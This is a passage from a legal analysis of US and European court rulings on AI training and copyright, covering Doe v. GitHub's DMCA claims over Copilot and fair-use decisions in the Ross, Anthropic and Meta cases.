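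The plaintiffs replied that the companies had done more than leave names out. They said the companies had copied complete files, including the notices, and that the notices had disappeared either when the companies prepared the training data or when Copilot produced its output. This is the plaintiffs' best argument, because deleting a header from a stored file is clearly removal. But they conceded in their opening brief that it was "not yet fully clear" how the companies had removed the notices. OpenAI objected that the plaintiffs had not alleged this in their complaint, and that Tigar had said at the first hearing that the case "is not about training".

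Three judges heard the appeal on 11 February 2026. According to Courthouse News' *AI companies urge Ninth Circuit to make copyright decisions clear*, Judge Eric Miller told the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jesse Panuccio, that they needed a "nonspeculative, realistic possibility" of Copilot reproducing their code without attribution. GitHub's lawyer, Chris Cariello, said the plaintiffs had to explain how the stripping happened, because "stripping is an act". Lisa Blatt, for OpenAI, asked the court to reject the identity rule and also to make clear that the DMCA gives authors no right to attribution.

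### The decision of 16 September 2026

The court ruled for the companies. Miller (2026) wrote the opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* and first had to establish that the plaintiffs could bring the claim. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered or faces a concrete injury. The plaintiffs wanted to prevent future copying, so they needed to show a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their own code. OpenAI called the injury hypothetical and manufactured.

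The court disagreed because the complaint contained examples of Copilot producing "essentially verbatim" copies of the plaintiffs' code and alleged that such copying would increase as the model grew. The court found this enough to establish a plausible risk, but it was judging the allegations and had no evidence about how often the copying happens.

The plaintiffs lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". By their own account, Copilot predicts the most statistically likely continuation of a prompt from patterns in its training code. Miller concluded that this creates new works "that never contained that information", so they had no notice to remove. A plaintiff has to allege that the defendant removed or altered CMI on a copy of an existing work, not just that similar code appeared without a notice.

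The court refused to consider the other theory, that the companies had stripped notices during training. It held that the plaintiffs had forfeited this argument by not raising it in time. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given the court enough notice that they wished to pursue it.

An invented example shows where the two readings differ. Ana publishes a file with her copyright notice and the MIT licence at the top, followed by a 20-line function that sorts version numbers. OpenAI trains a model on the file. Months later, Ben types a comment asking how to sort version numbers, and Copilot gives him Ana's function with one variable renamed and no notice.

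On the plaintiffs' reading, the companies violated section 1202(b). Ana's function had a notice when they copied it and none when Ben received it, so they must have removed the notice, and the renamed variable makes no difference. On the court's reading, Ana has to identify something that once had the notice and then lost it. Ben's 20 lines never had it, because Copilot generated them as new text, so her claim would fail even if they matched her function exactly.

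Suppose instead that an OpenAI engineer had run a script that deleted the headers from the stored files before training. Ana could then argue that removing the notice from the copy of her file was a violation, but she would also have to show that OpenAI had reason to know the removal would help or conceal an infringement. The court did not decide whether such a claim would succeed.

Describing memorised output as a new work is awkward, because a machine-made copy can still infringe. But the decision doesn't depend on that description. Section 1202(b) prohibits removing a notice, and "remove" is a poor fit for even an exact copy if that copy never had one. Ana could more naturally sue for infringement, and the ruling does not affect that claim. The court also did not hold that Ben owns the function, so the decision gives little support to Friedman's statement that the output belongs to the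 operator.

The dispute had spread beyond code, and outside groups supported each side. The Authors Guild and publishers' associations filed a brief for the programmers, according to the list of filings in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation filed one for the companies. Writing for the foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the outcome "a big win" for internet users and programmers.

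The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, also supported the companies. Despite its headline about saving AI training, CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability after the ruling, and that similarity between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI. CCIA's brief had argued that training is fair use, but the court decided the appeal without ruling on that.

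### What is left of the case

Two claims for breach of contract remain. They were on hold during the appeal and can now proceed before Judge Tigar, unless the plaintiffs seek further review of the DMCA claim. If the plaintiffs did not ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, they have until 15 December 2026 to petition the Supreme Court, or longer with an extension.

The day after the decision, Anthropic cited it against music publishers who accuse the company of removing CMI from song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). A hearing on both sides' motions in that case was scheduled for 21 October.

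The courts in *Doe v. GitHub* have not ruled on whether training is fair use, and they may never do so, because the plaintiffs did not allege copyright infringement, the claim to which fair use is a defence. The question could still come up indirectly if GitHub argues that fair use freed it from the conditions of the open-source licences. That argument is weaker against the plaintiffs' claim under GitHub's own terms of service, because GitHub wrote those terms and agreed to them regardless of what copyright law allows.

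To get a direct answer, a programmer would have to register their code and sue for infringement. It is probably too late to sue over the training of the first Copilot model, because US law allows three years to bring a copyright claim and GitHub announced the product in June 2021. But later models involved new copying, and each new copy Copilot produces could support a separate claim.

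## How courts have ruled on AI training as fair use

The court in *Doe v. GitHub* never ruled on fair use, so the rulings relevant to Friedman's claim about training involve works other than code. The main rulings came from three US cases, all in 2025, and an appeals court has reviewed only the first.

| | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works copied | 2,243 editors' summaries from the legal database Westlaw | Millions of books | Books, including those of the 13 authors who sued |
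| How obtained | Through a contractor that used Westlaw | Bought and scanned, or downloaded from pirate sites | Downloaded from pirate sites |
| Product | A search tool that quoted court decisions | The chatbot Claude | The Llama language models |
| Purpose | Too close to Westlaw's | Very different from reading | Very different from reading |
| Market harm | Yes | None that counted | Possible, but not proved |
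| Result | Not fair use; upheld in 2026 | Training fair, pirated library not; settled | Fair use |

### The stricter test of purpose

Friedman made his claim when the test for transformative use was looser than the one these judges applied. Lower courts had often found a use transformative if it gave the original a new meaning or message. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher for a tribute to Prince. Goldsmith also licensed photographs of Prince to magazines.

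The Court considered only that licence, not Warhol's creation of the pictures. It asked how far the disputed use differed in purpose from the original, and found that both served as portraits for magazine stories about Prince. When the purposes are that similar and the copying is commercial, the defendant needs some other justification, such as the one a parodist has for borrowing from the song being mocked.

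A court applying *Warhol* to AI has to decide which use to examine. If it examines training, the purpose is very different from that of the original works, as OpenAI had told the patent office. If it examines the finished product, a model that writes articles or code may serve the same purpose as the works it was trained on. Much of the disagreement between the judges comes from this choice.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

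Thomson Reuters's Westlaw publishes court decisions with headnotes, which summarize the points of law in each one. Nobody owns the decisions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine to answer lawyers' questions with passages from the decisions themselves. According to the District of Delaware's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), Ross first tried to license Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters does not let anyone use Westlaw to develop a competitor.

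Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. According to the appeal opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from decisions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based many questions on headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's software learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It never showed users a headnote, and it could not write new text.

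Judge Stephanos Bibas thought in 2023 that a jury should decide the fair use question, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters. He had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable jury could doubt the copying. The nature of the headnotes and the amount that reached the public favoured Ross, but Bibas gave more weight to purpose and market harm. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag objected that the ruling gave little explanation of why Ross's copying differed from Google's scanning of books, beyond the fact that Ross's tool worked much as Westlaw does. Sag has since filed a brief supporting fair use in the OpenAI litigation.

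On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling. It was the first US appeal decision on whether AI training can be fair use, though Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She accepted that training was an intermediate step with arguably a slightly different use. But because it served a legal research service like Westlaw, the use was "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to Ross.

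The court also found harm to a second market, the licensing of headnotes as AI training text, which it wrote "is rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills (2026), *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). That title overstates the decision, because Montgomery-Reeves based the holding on Ross's aim of competing directly with Westlaw and on its highly similar purpose, and did not hold that a licensing market always defeats fair use. Earlier, in April 2026, the same court held that a website was probably making fair use of technical standards it republished word for word, because they had become part of building codes. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, that decision depended on the standards body's failure to prove that the website had usurped its market.

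Even Thomson Reuters had told the court that "there may be factual circumstances" in which copying for AI is fair use, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Interest groups nevertheless drew broad lessons from the decision. Madigan wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, which supports fair use for AI training, objected in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways.

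The merger doctrine matters for software because programmers often have only a few sensible ways to write a short function. Westlaw's editors try to keep headnotes under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but the Third Circuit still found the headnotes creative enough for copyright. A programmer could cite that finding to argue that a short function that involves some real choices also deserves protection.

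Ross says it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Third Circuit also gave Ross until 3 November 2026 to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026).

### The two rulings on books

Federal judges in San Francisco issued the other two rulings in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over a library of books that Anthropic had assembled for training and other uses. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

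Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He compared the model to a reader who learns from books how to write something different. He rejected the authors' complaint about a flood of competing books, saying it was no different from complaining that schools teach children to write well. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that the case would be different if they had.

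Judge Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had obtained the books. Scanning purchased books to replace the paper copies was fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not, even if some of them were later used for training. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) made the same distinction in its headline. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic was paying for the piracy, since it had won on training, though the settlement is sometimes cited as the price of unlicensed training. Because of the settlement, no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

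In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but put much more weight on the fourth factor, market harm. He considered three kinds of harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the authors' books, but tests had extracted no more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors had lost fees for licensing their books as training data. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because a developer owes a fee only if the use is not fair. The Third Circuit, by contrast, counted the market for training data in Thomson Reuters' favour.

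The third was market dilution. Someone with a language model can produce romance novels or magazine articles far faster than any writer, and enough of them could reduce sales of human writers' work even if none copies a particular book. Chhabria thought this would often defeat fair use. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because teaching a child does not let one person produce countless competing works. But the authors had hardly argued market dilution and had offered no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won. He stressed that his decision covered only these 13 authors and did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general. In 2026 the authors asked to appeal.

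Dilution is a contested theory. Copyright ordinarily protects authors from copying, but not from rivals who write new books on the same subject. But the fourth factor concerns how the defendant's use affects the market, and the use here includes copying millions of books to build the model that produces the competing books. No appeals court had adopted the theory when Chhabria wrote, and the result in his case did not depend on it.

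### The federal government and the pending cases

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, whose advice to Congress does not bind judges, concluded that some training uses may be fair and others not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm. It thought a developer would probably go beyond fair use by copying vast numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them, especially if the developer got the works illegally.

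The Justice Department later sided with the developers in the New York litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft. It told Judge Sidney Stein that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The litigation combines suits by The New York Times, other news publishers and authors. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the news publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and that the fair use motions were still undecided at the start of November 2026.

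On 30 October, OpenAI published extracts from 20 briefs supporting it, but none from those filed for the other side. The Copyright Alliance, for instance, told Stein that the developers were extracting "categorical holdings where there are none" from earlier fair use cases. The group has an interest in the outcome, but its criticism also applies to Friedman's claim. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither party. It argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

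*Concord v. Anthropic* is the case that most closely involves what Friedman calls "public data". Music publishers want Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training and in Claude's output. Anthropic answered that it needed essentially all the text publicly available on the web to train a general-purpose model and had collected the lyrics only as a by-product, according to *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026) by PayAuthors, which serves authors and law firms.

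PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes a filing in which the publishers turn this defence against Anthropic, arguing that if the company had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no justification for copying them. That is a clever use of *Warhol*, but the argument is too broad. A developer can need a large body of text without needing any one item in it, just as Google needed a large library but no particular novel. If every owner could win by showing that the model would work without their text, no large training set could qualify as fair use.

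Lee has given no clear sign of how she will rule. At the hearing on 21 October she appeared open to the fair use defence, Law360 reported in *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

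### The four factors applied to Copilot

A programmer who sued over training would first argue, citing *Warhol* and *Ross*, that Copilot serves the same purpose as the code it was trained on. People publish a date-parsing library so that others can parse dates in their programs, and a Copilot customer who asks for date-parsing code gets code that does the same job. GitHub charges for Copilot, so the programmer would say that training, as in *Ross*, was only a step towards a commercial product with that same purpose.

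GitHub would rely on *Bartz* and ask the court to focus on training itself, which teaches a model how code works so that it can write different code. It could add that Ross built its tool to replace a single product, whereas Copilot helps with almost any program and is not designed to replace a particular library. This distinction is persuasive for most of the code in the training set, but less so for small utility libraries, which a few lines from Copilot can make unnecessary.

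The nature of the work helps GitHub more than it helped Anthropic or Meta, whose cases involved expressive books. It also gives GitHub a way to use *Ross*. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that Bibas distinguished older decisions, which allowed companies to copy entire programs while developing their own, partly because they concerned functional computer code. Two of the leading decisions of this kind, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*, come from the Ninth Circuit. Unlike the Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*, they bind federal judges in California, where GitHub is based.

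Bibas also pointed out a limit to these precedents. The companies in them had to copy code to innovate, for example to discover what a program needed to run on a particular games console. That information was hidden in machine-readable code. Anyone can read the source code on GitHub, so OpenAI did not need to copy it to find hidden information. GitHub would have to argue instead that copying was necessary because a model cannot learn from a file without processing a copy of it.

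OpenAI copied whole files, but this probably would not defeat a fair use defence. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted that training reasonably required copying entire books, and Bibas counted the amount copied in Ross's favour because users never saw the headnotes. Copilot sometimes suggests code copied word for word, which makes GitHub's position on this factor somewhat weaker than Ross's and also distinguishes its case from *Bartz*, in which nobody alleged copied output.

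Proving market harm is the biggest obstacle for most open-source programmers challenging a fair use defence. Thomson Reuters lost customers to Ross, and novelists can try to prove dilution with sales figures, but the author of a free library under the MIT licence has no sales to lose. That author wants credit, and a copyleft author wants others to share their changes. The market factor does not easily cover either interest.

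Open-source programmers could try to show economic harm in two ways. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, a federal appeals court recognised that open-source authors gain economic benefits other than royalties, such as reputation and improvements from other programmers. The case was not about fair use, but a programmer could cite it to argue that lost credit reduces the value of the work, which the fourth factor covers as well as the market for it. The second argument is open to companies that offer code free under a copyleft licence and sell a separate licence to customers who want to keep their own source secret, as the makers of the Qt interface toolkit do. If such a company could show that customers had stopped paying because Copilot wrote a substitute, it would have the kind of evidence missing in *Kadrey*.

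The source of the code favours GitHub, because programmers put most of it on the site themselves. Alsup's ruling against the pirated library would therefore not apply, except perhaps where a user had uploaded someone else's code without permission. So the word "public" matters in Friedman's claim, because using public data helps a developer avoid the claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. But public availability does not make training fair. Ross lost on fair use even though its contractor worked from headnotes that any Westlaw subscriber could read.

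Under current rulings, GitHub would probably win if a typical open-source author sued it in California over training alone. It would have more difficulty defending a suit from a company with a licensing business and records of lost customers.

### Outside the United States

Fair use is an American doctrine, so Friedman's statement had no force in countries with different exceptions. Courts in the EU apply the exception for text and data mining, which Reda relied on in 2021 and which lets owners opt out. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg applied it to LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture while compiling a dataset for AI training. In November 2025 a Munich court had ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that the memorised lyrics were copies inside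 the model, and that the mining exception did not cover them. But that November the High Court in London, which is outside the EU system, held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Under the Munich court's approach, a company could lawfully collect public code for training and still infringe if its model memorised a protected function, even before the model output that function to a user.
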